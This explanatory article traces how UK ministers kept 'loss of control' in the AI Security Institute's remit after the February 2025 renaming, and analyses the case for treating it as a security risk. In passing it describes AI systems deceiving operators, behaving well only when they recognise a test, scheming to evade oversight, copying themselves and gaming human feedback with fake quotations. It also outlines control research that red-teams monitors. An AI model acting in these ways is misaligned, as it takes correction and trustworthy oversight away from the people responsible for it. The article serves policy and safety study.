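# Loss of control in the remit of the UK AI Security Institute since 2025

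## The institute and the meaning of loss of control before February 2025

The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, is the UK government's research body on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its researchers test AI systems from leading companies before and after release, study ways of making those systems safer, and report their findings to ministers and allied governments. According to its website, it has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It is not a regulator, and companies decide whether to release the systems it has tested.

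The institute studies several risks, including loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. This risk was in the institute's remit from the beginning and stayed there when ministers renamed the institute and narrowed its work. Ministers set the remit in press releases, speeches and papers presented to Parliament, rather than through an Act of Parliament, and could change it the same way. The wording of those documents is therefore the main evidence of what the institute was for.

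Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, announced the institute on 26 October 2023. It opened on 2 November, the last day of the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park, and took over the researchers of a temporary team called the Frontier AI Taskforce. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, explained the change to a House of Lords committee in a letter, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023). According to the launch press release, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute would examine every kind of risk, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to an extreme outcome that the government considered the least likely, "humanity losing control of AI completely". A longer policy paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), listed four priorities for early tests: abilities that malicious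 people could exploit, effects on society (including bias), the strength of the safeguards built into AI systems, and loss of control. Tests for loss of control would examine whether a system could deceive its operators, copy itself without help, or adapt when people tried to intervene.

### What the term means

The definition comes from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which ministers later cited as a source on the risk. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner, chaired the work. The UK government had commissioned him in its role as host of the Bletchley summit. The institute and Mila, Bengio's research centre in Quebec, provided the secretariat. The report therefore has close ties to the institute, whose remit it describes well. But the 96 experts who contributed had full discretion over the content, and a disclaimer separates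 their conclusions from the views of any government. Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that took office in 2024, signed a foreword with his French counterpart. In it, they praise the report as a common reference point but do not mention loss of control.

Bengio and colleagues define control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways. They define loss of control as a hypothetical future scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can do a wide variety of tasks) operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". By this definition, a chatbot that insults customers until its owner switches it off has malfunctioned, but its owner has not lost control of it, because the owner was able to stop it.

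The definition does not require a disaster either. The report points out that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly and in large numbers without bringing down the internet. Some experts find it credible that loss of control could lead to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity, although the report says researchers have described only in broad terms how it would lead to catastrophe.

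Some researchers use the term more loosely. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) says loss of control begins when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, which would include many cases where they can still shut the system down. The paper also restates the passive and active routes to loss of control that Bengio and colleagues had described, so this part of the 2025 vocabulary was still in use in October 2026.

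On the passive route, people hand important decisions to AI systems and stop exercising real oversight, even though no system resists them. The decisions may come too fast, or be too complex or opaque, for anyone to check. Or people may trust the system and not be required to check it. Competition adds to the pressure to delegate, because a company or government that delegates more may stay ahead of its rivals.

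A lender's staff might at first read every loan decision that an AI system recommends, then skim them after a year of good results, and after three years just click "approve". Nobody would have decided to give up control, but by then nobody in the office could explain why the system turned an applicant down, and competitors who answer in seconds would have made it too expensive to go back to checking by hand.

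The evidence for this route comes partly from research into automation bias, the tendency of people to rely complacently on a machine's recommendations. The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, notes that evidence of this bias in work with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. It treats the larger worry, that weakened human judgment could undermine oversight of AI in critical sectors, as highly speculative. Bengio and colleagues had already remarked in 2025 that passive scenarios received particularly little study.

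Most researchers have in mind the active route, in which AI systems undermine control, for example by hiding what they are doing from users or making themselves hard to shut down.

Someone could cause loss of control deliberately by instructing a sufficiently capable system to resist interference and ignore any later order to stop. They might want to cause harm or protect the system from outsiders. They might also have ideological reasons, as some AI researchers have argued that humanity should cede control to superior machines. Without good safeguards, one person could do this alone. Bengio and colleagues found little work on preventing deliberate loss of control and limited evidence about how many people would want to cause it.

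It can also happen through misalignment, a system's tendency to use its abilities in ways that conflict with what both its developers and its users intend. One cause is bad feedback during training. In one study, people under time pressure judged an AI system's text summaries, and the system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less accurate and included fake quotations. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from good feedback. Researchers rewarded a game-playing system for picking up a coin that was at first always in the same spot. The system learned to go to that spot and ignored the coin when it appeared elsewhere.

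A mistaken lesson of this kind threatens control once a system can tell whether anyone is watching. The report compares this to a dog that is scolded for jumping on the sofa and learns to stay off it only when its owner is at home. An AI system that had learned a similar lesson would behave well in any test it recognised as one. Researchers call this deceptive alignment, and by January 2025 they had studied it mainly in artificial set-ups.

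A more abstract argument for expecting loss of control is that most goals are harder to achieve reliably while an overseer can interfere, so a system pursuing almost any goal has some incentive to escape oversight. Mathematical models of highly capable, goal-directed systems support this. In these models, if training leaves a system with the wrong goals, those goals disproportionately lead it to undermine control. The models are hard to apply to real systems, though. Some of the key ones assume that every way of generalising from training is equally likely, which Bengio and colleagues call wrong, and nobody can yet directly observe an AI system's "goals" to check them.

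### How far the experts disagreed

The experts broadly agreed that AI in January 2025 lacked the capabilities to pose the risk. They disagreed about the next several years. Some considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and some gave it a modest likelihood but thought it deserved attention because the harm could be so severe. Bengio and colleagues report a similar range of views on the timing of a group of emerging risks that includes loss of control. Some experts thought these risks were decades away, while others thought that AI could cause society-wide harm within a few years.

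Two separate questions contribute to this disagreement. The first is whether future systems will have the necessary abilities. The report lists ten candidates, including deception, persuasion, offensive cyber skills, replication without help, and "scheming", which means pursuing a goal in ways that evade oversight. Nobody knows which combination would suffice, and the answer depends on what a system has access to and what safeguards surround it. The experts thought AI was unlikely to reach that level within several years unless progress were extremely rapid, in which case they could not rule it out.

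Loss of control also depends on whether a system with these abilities would use them against its overseers, and the evidence on misalignment was mixed. Human feedback had made AI systems less prone to some unwanted behaviour, such as offensive answers. But as systems grew more capable, they seemed in some settings to get better at exploiting flaws in the feedback.

The experts agreed that existing AI could not undermine human control, but they had also seen modest advances towards the abilities it would need to do so. Tests of o1, then the newest model from the US company OpenAI, had shown what one outside research organisation described as the basic capabilities for simple scheming. After the experts stopped writing on 5 December 2024, but before the report was published, OpenAI announced much stronger results for its next model, o3. Bengio added a note saying that these results might affect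 risks including loss of control, and asking readers to bear in mind that AI had advanced since the text was written. In a briefing for a debate in January 2026, the House of Lords Library still told peers that experts agreed AI could not yet undermine human control. It based this on the January 2025 report and an October 2025 update to it, so the briefing is not an independent assessment.

The disagreement made it hard for governments to decide whether to prepare early or wait for clear evidence. If progress was fast and deceptive alignment common, waiting could leave too little time to prepare. But preparation costs money, and the risk might never materialise. Bengio and colleagues left the decision to policymakers, following a rule that the report would not recommend specific policies.

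### Loss of control and misuse

The *International AI Safety Report* classes misuse, or harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool, as malicious use. This category covers fake content, the manipulation of public opinion, cyber-attacks, and biological and chemical weapons. The report lists loss of control with unreliable answers and bias under malfunctions, which can cause harm even when no user intends any. In February 2025, ministers dropped bias from the institute's focus but kept loss of control.

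British government documents had treated misuse and loss of control as separate risks since 2023. *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper published in October 2023, before the Bletchley summit, gave each its own heading. Under loss of control, it distinguished people handing over control from AI systems actively reducing it. The declaration that governments signed at the summit, which the House of Lords Library quotes, states that the risks may come from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

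Misuse and loss of control call for different defences. A developer can guard against misuse by training a model to refuse dangerous requests. That defence relies on the model doing what its developer wants, which it no longer does under loss of control.

The two risks overlap somewhat, though. A person who deliberately puts an AI system beyond anyone's control is a malicious user and also causes a loss of control. Hacking skill is relevant to both risks because it helps criminals and is one of the abilities that might let a system escape its overseers. The institute can therefore learn about both by testing how well a model can break into computers.

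"Security" also had a narrower meaning in 2023 than the institute's later name might suggest. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and reducing harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and AI security as protecting AI systems from attack, theft and leaks. The institute's scope included both, but under these definitions accidental loss of human control over an AI system was a safety matter.

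### The institute's position at the start of 2025

In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute published a review of its first year. Its staff wrote that "AI safety isn't sci-fi" and named three worries: that people might use powerful models for cyber-attacks, that models "might resist human control", and that people might use them to persuade and manipulate populations. Their response to all three was to measure the risk. The review does not rank the three, and it does not repeat the founding press release's description of losing control as the most unlikely risk.

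The review does not use the phrase "loss of control". According to its staff, the institute's tests covered cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agent capabilities, safeguards, and impacts on society. Autonomous agent capabilities are the closest match, since an AI agent can plan and act with little human oversight, but the review does not state this connection. The staff do mention oversight directly when they describe the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where 28 international partners agreed that frontier models should not have certain capabilities without appropriate safeguards. The agreed text named two: offensive chemical and biological capabilities, and the potential ability to evade human oversight.

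The institute had tested 16 models by its first anniversary. It kept some results private because they contained sensitive material. The review does not report how any model did in the autonomy tests.

Two months later, on 13 January, the UK government published its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). Kyle had commissioned Matt Clifford, a technology investor, to work out how Britain could gain more from AI. Most of the plan concerns computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in public services, but its twenty-third recommendation was to "continue to support and grow" the institute so that it could expand its research on model evaluations, foundational safety and societal resilience. Clifford argued that it was the first safety institute to test frontier models before release, that it brought the UK growing international influence, and that it needed continued investment to attract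 leading researchers. He also wanted any future regulation to preserve the trust it had built with AI companies.

Ministers agreed to Clifford's recommendation the same day. In its response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), the UK government promised to confirm the institute's funding through its coming spending reviews and said it intended to make the institute a statutory body. It also promised to consult on legislation against "the critical risks" of the next generation of the most powerful models, without naming those risks. Neither the recommendation nor the response mentions loss of control or proposes that the institute give up any of its work.

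## What the February 2025 announcements said about loss of control

A month after ministers promised to keep supporting the AI Safety Institute, Kyle renamed it. He announced the change on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, and DSIT published a press release and the text of his speech the same day. Earlier that week, Britain and the United States had refused to sign the closing declaration of an AI summit in Paris. On 24 February Kyle explained the decision to Parliament in a written statement and in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee that scrutinises his department.

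The four texts share many sentences, and their descriptions of weapons, cyber-attacks and crime hardly vary. They differ on the prospect of AI systems escaping human control. The press release does not mention it. In the speech, Kyle called it catastrophic. In the statement and the letter, he kept a warning about risks from AI models themselves but left out the sentence about catastrophe. None of the four texts contains the phrase "loss of control".

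### The press release

The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* opens by announcing stronger protection against AI-related crime and risks to national security, a new team in the institute to study criminal misuse, and an agreement with the US company Anthropic on the opportunities of AI. The government said the institute's new name reflected its focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". Its examples were all of people using AI to do harm, by developing chemical and biological weapons, carrying out cyber-attacks, or committing crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

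Kyle's quotation in the release also concerns people who misuse AI. He promised to protect citizens from "those who would look to use AI against our institutions" and expected the institute to help Britain tackle the threat they pose. That description would not cover a system that escaped its owner's control without anyone intending it.

Some of the wording is still broad enough to include loss of control. The examples follow the words "such as", so the list is not complete, and the institute's general task was to study "the most serious risks posed by the technology". Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change". Taken literally, this kept everything in the existing remit, including the tests for deception and self-copying that the government had planned in 2023. But only readers who already knew about those plans could have inferred that the tests were included.

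In the release, the government explicitly excluded some subjects, stating that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The release has no such sentence about loss of control.

Journalists were writing about the release before Kyle had spoken. Late on 13 February, Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance’s Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) described an institute focused on AI's most extreme risks, such as cyber-attacks and bioweapons. It also quoted a line from Kyle that is missing from the published release, so some journalists may have had a slightly different version. An hour later, just after midnight in London, Fortune published David Meyer's *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform* (2025). Meyer recalled that the institute's founders had been worried about humanity losing control of a superintelligent AI. He concluded that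 the institute "no longer appears to be focusing on" the potential for AI to run amok, and he asked its chair, Ian Hogarth, why. Later that day Meyer added comments from a critic of the change, but the article still included no answer from Hogarth.

Meyer's view of the institute was wrong, as the speech showed within hours, but it was a fair reading of the release, which contained nothing to contradict it.

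The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that crime and security were already part of the institute's remit, which "currently also covers" wider effects on society and the risk of AI becoming autonomous. It did not say whether the work on autonomy would continue.

### Kyle's speech in Munich

*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* is mostly about economic growth and misuse. Kyle began by rejecting "the doomsayers and the pessimists", then argued that Britain could enjoy the benefits of AI only if it dealt with the risks, because businesses would not use a technology they could not trust. His first examples were all of people misusing AI. State-sponsored hackers were writing malicious code with it, fraudsters had stolen $25 million by imitating bank officials on a live video call, and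 some people had used it to help plan violent acts. He stressed that these harms were already happening.

After announcing the new name, Kyle described the work of the institute's scientists. They were researching whether AI could assist with chemical and biological weapons, and building on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security, to learn how AI might help attackers. They also wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control". Kyle therefore included loss of control in the institute's work, alongside weapons and cyber-attacks. "Want to understand" is slightly weaker than "are researching", but the difference may only be stylistic.

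He went on to claim that the institute's research showed "those risks are clear". The findings he gave support the claim unevenly:

- AI models had for the first time performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions.
- The safeguards meant to stop models from doing harm were not good enough.
- Every model the institute had tested was vulnerable to attempts to get around its safeguards.
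- Capabilities would almost certainly keep improving, and new risks would emerge from AI agents that complete tasks with little human instruction.

The results on chemistry, biology and safeguards matter mainly for misuse, since they concern what a model knows and how easily a user can get it to help. Only the last item is directly about human control, and it is a prediction. Kyle offered no test result on whether a system could evade its overseers. The institute's review of its first year, published three months earlier, did not include one either.

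Kyle returned to the subject near the end, saying that people needed to think about the risks of tomorrow "and the day after that", and that AI agents that could act on their own were beginning to appear. Citing the International AI Safety Report, he said risks could come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. Nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, he said, but Britain was putting AI into its economy and critical infrastructure and must not ignore them. He said that losing "oversight and control of advanced AI systems" "would be catastrophic", particularly in the case of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term for AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work, and that this loss had to be "avoided at all costs".

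Kyle argued that loss of control would be so bad that the government had to study it despite the uncertainty. He did not claim that it was likely or say when it might happen. He was firmer about how bad it would be than Bengio and colleagues, who did not treat disaster as a necessary part of loss of control.

Immediately after saying that the country must avoid this outcome at all costs, Kyle said that the institute's testing was "not a barrier to market access" and would not block innovation. He gave the institute no power to stop the release of a system that failed a test. He did have legislation in mind. *The AI Security era has begun*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer from the same day, quotes a report in The Times that he intended to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements compulsory. This plan does not appear in the speech, the press release, the written statement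 or the letter.

### Hogarth's two statements

Hogarth had chaired the institute and the taskforce that preceded it since June 2023. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) lists him as chair of the AI Security Institute from 10 February, four days before Kyle announced that name. This is probably because his previous term ended on 9 February and officials filled in the new title afterwards.

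In the UK government press release, he said that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security" and that it had built a team to evaluate "serious risks to the public". He called the criminal misuse team and closer ties with the national security community the next stage of that work. Neither his quotation nor the rest of the release addresses control of AI systems.

Hogarth addressed loss of control in another statement, which Transformer printed below its extracts from the release. He said that bad actors were not the only possible threat to "our security", and that the institute continued to take seriously the possibility of other risks. He gave the example of "maintaining oversight and control of AGI-like systems".

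The two statements are compatible, since nothing in the press release statement rules out the other. But they would have given readers different impressions of the institute. In the statement that Transformer printed, Hogarth counted losing control of an AI system as a security threat, even though it need not involve an enemy, and by saying "continue" he implied that the institute was already working on it. Kyle also paired "oversight and control" with AGI in his speech. Both men may have been working from the same briefing, though neither said so.

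Unlike Meyer, Transformer's writer thought the renaming refocused the institute on catastrophic and existential risks, and he disagreed with people who saw it as a retreat from them. He argued, mainly on political grounds, that advocates had made catastrophic risks harder to tackle by linking them to disputes about bias, and that the government had sensibly separated the two. He also thought ministers were mostly trying to please Donald Trump. Hogarth's remark gives some direct support to his view of the renaming, since it shows that control remained on the institute's list.

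### What Kyle told Parliament

In the written statement *AI Security Institute*, which a minister issued in the Lords on his behalf, Kyle (2025) said that the new name better reflected the team's "essential remit" and the priorities it had always had. He used almost identical words in the Commons version (Kyle, 2025).

The statement keeps the speech's overall argument but omits loss of control from its description of the team's focus. In Munich, Kyle had listed weapons, cyber-attacks and human control. In the statement he listed weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, as the press release had done.

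Kyle raised loss of control again, less clearly, in the second-to-last paragraph. He repeated that AI models might themselves be a source of risk "without the checks and balances of people directing them", that nobody knew the full extent of these risks, and that the country must not ignore them. He added that the institute would be "critical to this mission".

Kyle (2025) wrote to Onwurah in similar terms on the same day. He listed the misuse risks near the top of the letter and gave the warning about models in its final substantive paragraph, which he introduced by saying that the government should not focus only on today's risks. He also promised to keep both Houses informed about the institute and to place a copy of the letter in their libraries.

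Both texts stop before the sentence about catastrophe, and they omit the line about AI undermining human control and the remark about agents that act of their own accord. In Munich, Kyle had used the sentence about catastrophe to explain why a poorly understood risk deserved attention. He told MPs that something might go wrong with the models, but not what he feared might happen.

That leaves the remaining phrase rather vague, because a model that gives a patient the wrong dose is also a risk from the model itself. The phrase would cover a biased model too, although Kyle had just told both Houses that the institute would not concentrate on bias. The clause about people directing the models is the only real hint that he had human control in mind. Someone who had read the letter but not the speech might well miss the reference.

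Kyle did not explain the cuts. The warning about catastrophe may have seemed better suited to an audience of defence and foreign policy specialists, or officials may have wanted a shorter text for Parliament, but these are guesses. The full speech had been on the government's website for ten days, so he was not hiding the passage.

### The four texts compared

| Text | Crime | Cyber | Chemical and biological | Loss of control |
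|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, press release, 14 February | "fraud and child sexual abuse" | "to carry out cyber-attacks" | "to develop chemical and biological weapons" | No mention |
| Kyle, Munich speech, 14 February | "using AI deepfakes to assist in fraud" | "help malicious actors commit cyber-attacks" | "assist with the development of chemical and biological weapons" | "undermine human control"; "would be catastrophic" |
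| Kyle, written statement (Commons), 24 February | "fraud and child sexual abuse" | "to carry out cyberattacks" | "to develop chemical and biological weapons" | "from the models themselves" |
| Kyle, letter to Onwurah, 24 February | "fraud and child sexual abuse" | "to carry out cyber-attacks" | "to develop chemical and biological weapons" | "from the models themselves" |

Ministers kept loss of control in the institute's remit, but gave it less prominence than misuse and left it out of the press release. All four texts name the misuse risks plainly. The statement and the letter describe the institute's purpose in terms of those risks, and their warning about models comes near the end, as a matter for the future. The speech is the only text that also mentions control when describing what the scientists were doing.

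To address the misuse risks, the institute would work with the National Cyber Security Centre on cyber-attacks, with a defence laboratory on dangerous science, and with the Home Office (the interior ministry) on crime. Kyle named no partner, new team or new project for loss of control. But the texts do not show how the institute divided its money or staff, so it is unclear how much work it was doing on each risk.

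Ministers later used plainer language. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer from January 2026, a junior DSIT minister mentioned "loss of control presented by autonomous systems" in the same sentence as chemical and biological weapons (Narayan, 2026).

### What ministers added

The criminal misuse team was the most visible addition. The UK government said it would research crime and security issues that threatened British citizens, including ways to stop abusers from using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. This work was meant to support a plan, announced earlier in February, to make it illegal to own AI tools optimised for producing such images. In Munich, Kyle said that reports of AI-generated abuse material found online by the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove it, had quadrupled in a year.

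It is unclear whether the team had started work by 24 February. Kyle told Onwurah that he had launched it, but said in a written statement the same day that the institute "will" launch it. He gave no figure for its size or budget. The Independent reported that the team would also tackle chemical weapons and cyber-attacks, but in the government's texts those subjects belong to the institute as a whole. The team did not take over the work on human control either, since a later list of AISI's research areas has criminal misuse and autonomous systems under separate headings.

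Ministers also announced a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a research body inside the Ministry of Defence. According to the government press release, its purpose was to assess the risks of frontier AI. Kyle was more specific in the speech, saying that the two bodies would assess "dual-use scientific capabilities", meaning abilities that serve peaceful research but could also help someone build a weapon. Some of this cooperation may already have been under way, because in the letter he described it in the present tense and said that the institute would "continue" to work with partners across government.

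The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* inferred from the partnership that ministers were turning towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. The February texts describe joint work on risks and do not mention military use of AI.

In a third addition, Kyle instructed the institute to take "a leading role" in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. Anyone can download and run an open model, whereas people use a closed one through the company that made it. Kyle praised US companies for taking security risks seriously, then said the government had to scrutinise every model regardless of its origin. Earlier in the speech he had cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as proof of how suddenly AI could advance. He did not say the instruction was aimed at Chinese models, though DeepSeek's recent success makes this a natural guess.

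The instruction is missing from the press release, but Kyle repeated it in the statement and the letter. He justified it by saying that "a security risk is a security risk, no matter where it comes from". Kyle did not make the connection, but in principle this applies to loss of control as much as to misuse. It perhaps applies more strongly to open models, because a developer cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. He also told the Munich audience that the government would share the results with allies but could not discuss them publicly, so the public might never learn what such tests had found.

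### What ministers dropped

Ministers said that the institute would leave bias and freedom of speech alone, but they did not describe the change consistently. The press release presented it as a decision about the future, saying that the institute "will not focus" on these subjects. In Munich, Kyle used the present tense, saying that the scientists were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counted as bias. In the written statement, he said that their work did not "centre on" these subjects and that the new name reflected the priorities they had "always" had.

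Kyle's "always" is hard to accept for bias. The government's 2023 plan for the institute made effects on society, including bias, one of four priorities for early tests. Meyer pointed out that the institute had also invited grant applications for research on the manipulation of public opinion and on biased AI in transport and emergency services. Loss of control was another of the four priorities, so Kyle's claim of continuity fits it much better, although he did not include it in the list that followed.

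As of 14 February, nobody had explained who would take over the work on bias. Fortune asked the government but received no reply before it published. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" and that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for these harms. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting the problem could turn the public against the technology. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

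In an answer to Parliament ten days later, Kyle said that DSIT dealt with these matters elsewhere. He cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias and discrimination, and DSIT's work on AI assurance, which concerns the safe and responsible adoption of AI across the economy. He did not identify any programme that dealt with freedom of speech.

### The institute's website

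The news organisation Politico found that the institute had also rewritten parts of its website. According to Politico's report, as quoted by Transformer, the institute had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" as a reason for evaluating models, and "public accountability" with keeping the "public safe and secure". It had removed references to AI creating "unequal outcomes" and "harming individual welfare".

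Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* (2025) also reported Politico's findings and noted that the new language matched themes in US vice-president JD Vance's speech at the Paris summit. Vance had said that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety".

Every change in the quoted passage concerns the effects of AI on society or the institute's duties to the public, and none concerns human control. AISI's home page lists "autonomous capabilities" as a subject for testing, alongside cyber, chemical and biological misuse, but the text is undated, so it is unclear whether the wording predates the renaming. The same page mentions research on societal resilience, the term that Politico noticed. Clifford had already used that term in his January plan, before the renaming.

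## The case for treating loss of control as a security risk, and its critics

Kyle gave several reasons for the institute's new name, but he never explained in one place why a security body should study AI systems that escape human control. His Munich speech contains the parts of an explanation, and he repeated most of them to Parliament. Together they make a good case for keeping loss of control in the remit, but they give much less guidance on how much of the institute's money and staff it should get.

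### The argument in four premises

No minister set the argument out in steps, so what follows is a reconstruction:

1. The institute studies the most serious risks that AI poses.
2. Serious harm to citizens or to the state is a security matter, even if no enemy causes it.
3. Experts warn that harm could come from AI models themselves, as well as from people who misuse them.
4. Britain is putting AI into its economy and critical infrastructure, so it cannot ignore a risk merely because nobody yet knows how large it is.

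If all four hold, an institute for AI security should study loss of control.

Kyle made the first, third and fourth claims almost in these words, but left the second unstated, though his argument depends on it. Just before announcing the new name in Munich, he said he meant risks to people, "their way of life, and the sovereignty and stability which underpins it". He described the risks by what they threaten and did not require that anyone intend the harm. Hogarth was more direct in the statement that Transformer printed, counting trouble in controlling AGI-like systems as a possible threat to security.

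### Which risks are the most serious

Ministers did not explain whether a serious risk meant one that would do enormous harm, or one that would do great harm and is also likely. Loss of control belongs near the top of any list ranked by harm alone, but it has no agreed place once likelihood is counted. The experts whom Kyle cited disagree about how likely it is, and the government that founded the institute had called it the most unlikely risk of all.

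In Munich, Kyle argued from the size of the harm, calling loss of control catastrophic. The texts for Parliament left that warning out, which weakened the argument. Kyle described to MPs and peers a risk of unknown extent, which might turn out to be small, so they had no stated reason to rank it among the most serious.

The rest of the list does not follow from the first premise either. Ministers included fraud, which ruins some victims but does not threaten the state, and excluded bias, which can also do grave harm to individuals. Fraud differs from bias mainly in being a crime. So ministers seem to have included some risks because of their scale and others because they involve crime. Loss of control can qualify only because of its scale, unless somebody causes it on purpose. The institute published its own criteria for choosing risks in May 2025.

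### Security without an enemy

The second premise is easy to defend in general terms. A pandemic that starts naturally can fill hospitals and leave an army short of soldiers, and a government that prepared only for deliberate outbreaks would fail to protect its people. In a guest commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank in London, a retiring member of the House of Lords applied similar reasoning to AI. The peer, who had seen official information about the destruction a nuclear war would cause, considered superintelligent AI a threat on that scale and argued that systems able to evade human control would by themselves compromise British sovereignty and national security. The commentary shows that someone with a background in defence could accept the premise, but it is not evidence that such systems are coming.

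Critics of the institute's new name object more to the word "security" than to the idea that loss of control is dangerous. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, pointed out in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) that English speakers use "safety" for things that may be inherently faulty, such as aircraft and nuclear plants, and "security" where they fear an attack. Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both. The group accepted that a new name may change nothing else, but it saw this one as a potentially dangerous narrowing of focus.

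In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), Mando Rachovitsa, a specialist in human rights law at the University of Nottingham, defines AI security as protecting AI models, systems and infrastructure from external threats and malicious actors, and AI safety as dealing with the full range of intentional and unintentional risks. She concludes that the AI Security Institute now works only on security. Under her definition, which is close to the one the British government used in 2023, an accidental loss of control would fall outside the institute's work. But so would much of the work that ministers plainly gave it, such as dealing with criminals who use chatbots to write fraudulent emails, because those criminals are not attacking the chatbot. Ministers had evidently begun to use "security" to mean protecting the country from AI as well as protecting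 AI from attackers, and loss of control fits that wider meaning.

The habits of security bodies also raise a practical worry. They are used to facing adversaries, so they look for someone with a motive, try to learn that person's methods and keep their own findings secret. Kyle had already ruled out discussing the institute's test results in public. Secrecy makes sense for a test that shows which questions get useful weapons advice from a model, but less sense for evidence that a model deceives its operators, because outside researchers would need that evidence to check the finding and look for a remedy.

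The best reply is that the two risks involve some of the same abilities and defences. One set of hacking tests, for example, can inform work on both. AISI's website describes control research as designing safety measures that still work when an AI system deliberately tries to get around them. Some of these measures come from cyber security, while others rely on AI monitors or human auditors. To test them, a "red team" plays the attacker, using stand-in models and artificial environments to simulate what a misaligned model would do. In effect, the researchers treat the model as the missing adversary, like an employee who may be working against the firm.

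This overlap has limits because, as AISI warns, safeguards against misuse are not designed to resist a misaligned system. Work on control is also at an earlier stage. *Reflections on AISI*, by someone who helped set up the institute's team on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe in a stated setting), explains that companies already had safeguards against biological misuse, and the institute could concentrate on breaking them. When its control research began, no developer had similar defences against its own models, so the researchers had to simulate defences and then attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitors to guard against their own models.

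All of this concerns the active route to loss of control, in which an AI system works against its overseers. On the passive route, people stop checking the system's output, and there is no adversary. If a lender's staff approve every AI recommendation unread, the lender needs auditors and enough staff with time to check, rather than a red team. This work is closer to aviation safety than to counter-espionage. A security institute can study the problem, but its habits and partners give it no particular advantage.

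### The experts' warning and critical infrastructure

Kyle fairly told his audience that the *International AI Safety Report* raised the possibility of harm from models themselves, and he did not claim that the experts agreed it would happen. But he also said that the report "warns us" that we "must consider" the possibility, which sounds more like advice than its writers intended, since their rule was to recommend no specific policies.

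The third premise is therefore true, but it is a claim about what some experts think possible. The House of Lords Library told peers that AI could not yet undermine human control, but it also quoted the report's observation that some systems "have begun to display rudimentary versions" of the abilities they would need. People inside the institute also acknowledged the dispute. *Reflections on AISI* describes "wide disagreement about the plausibility of the threat and its details".

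Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute used the same report to criticise the government. In a statement printed in Mark Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, he noted that the report describes well-established harms from bias, discrimination and privacy violations. Ministers had thus cited the report for a disputed risk while removing one that it treats as established. They could answer that a small chance of catastrophe outweighs certain but lesser harm. That position is respectable, but it again depends on the claim about catastrophe, which is missing from the texts for Parliament.

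Premise four combines a rule of caution with the fact that Britain is deploying AI widely, which the government was encouraging. On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. But deployment is less closely tied to loss of control than Kyle suggested. He warned of catastrophe from advanced systems, AGI in particular, while the systems that firms and hospitals were adopting in 2025 lacked the abilities to escape anyone's control.

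Deployment matters more directly on the passive route, where the danger is dependence itself. If a power company builds its operations around an AI system and lets the engineers who used to do the work leave, it may find the system very hard to switch off, even if the system does nothing to resist. Deployment also matters on the active route, because a future system with access to a power grid could do more damage than one without it.

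The rule of caution is that a country must not ignore a risk whose extent it does not know. On its own, this rule would bring almost any risk into the institute's remit. Nobody knows the full extent of AI's effects on jobs or democracy either, and Rachovitsa defends research on neglected social harms with a similar argument, that they will remain speculative unless somebody investigates them. The rule also doesn't determine how a country should respond to a risk. Someone who accepted the last two premises could just as well conclude that Britain should put AI into critical infrastructure more slowly, but Kyle took deployment for granted and asked only for research.

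### How far the argument reaches

Even if all four premises hold, they establish only a duty not to ignore the risk, which an institute with more than 100 technical staff could meet by asking one of them to follow the literature. To decide between one researcher and forty, ministers would have had to compare loss of control with weapons, hacking and crime, and form some view of how likely it was and what government research could achieve that others could not. Kyle made no such comparison in February 2025.

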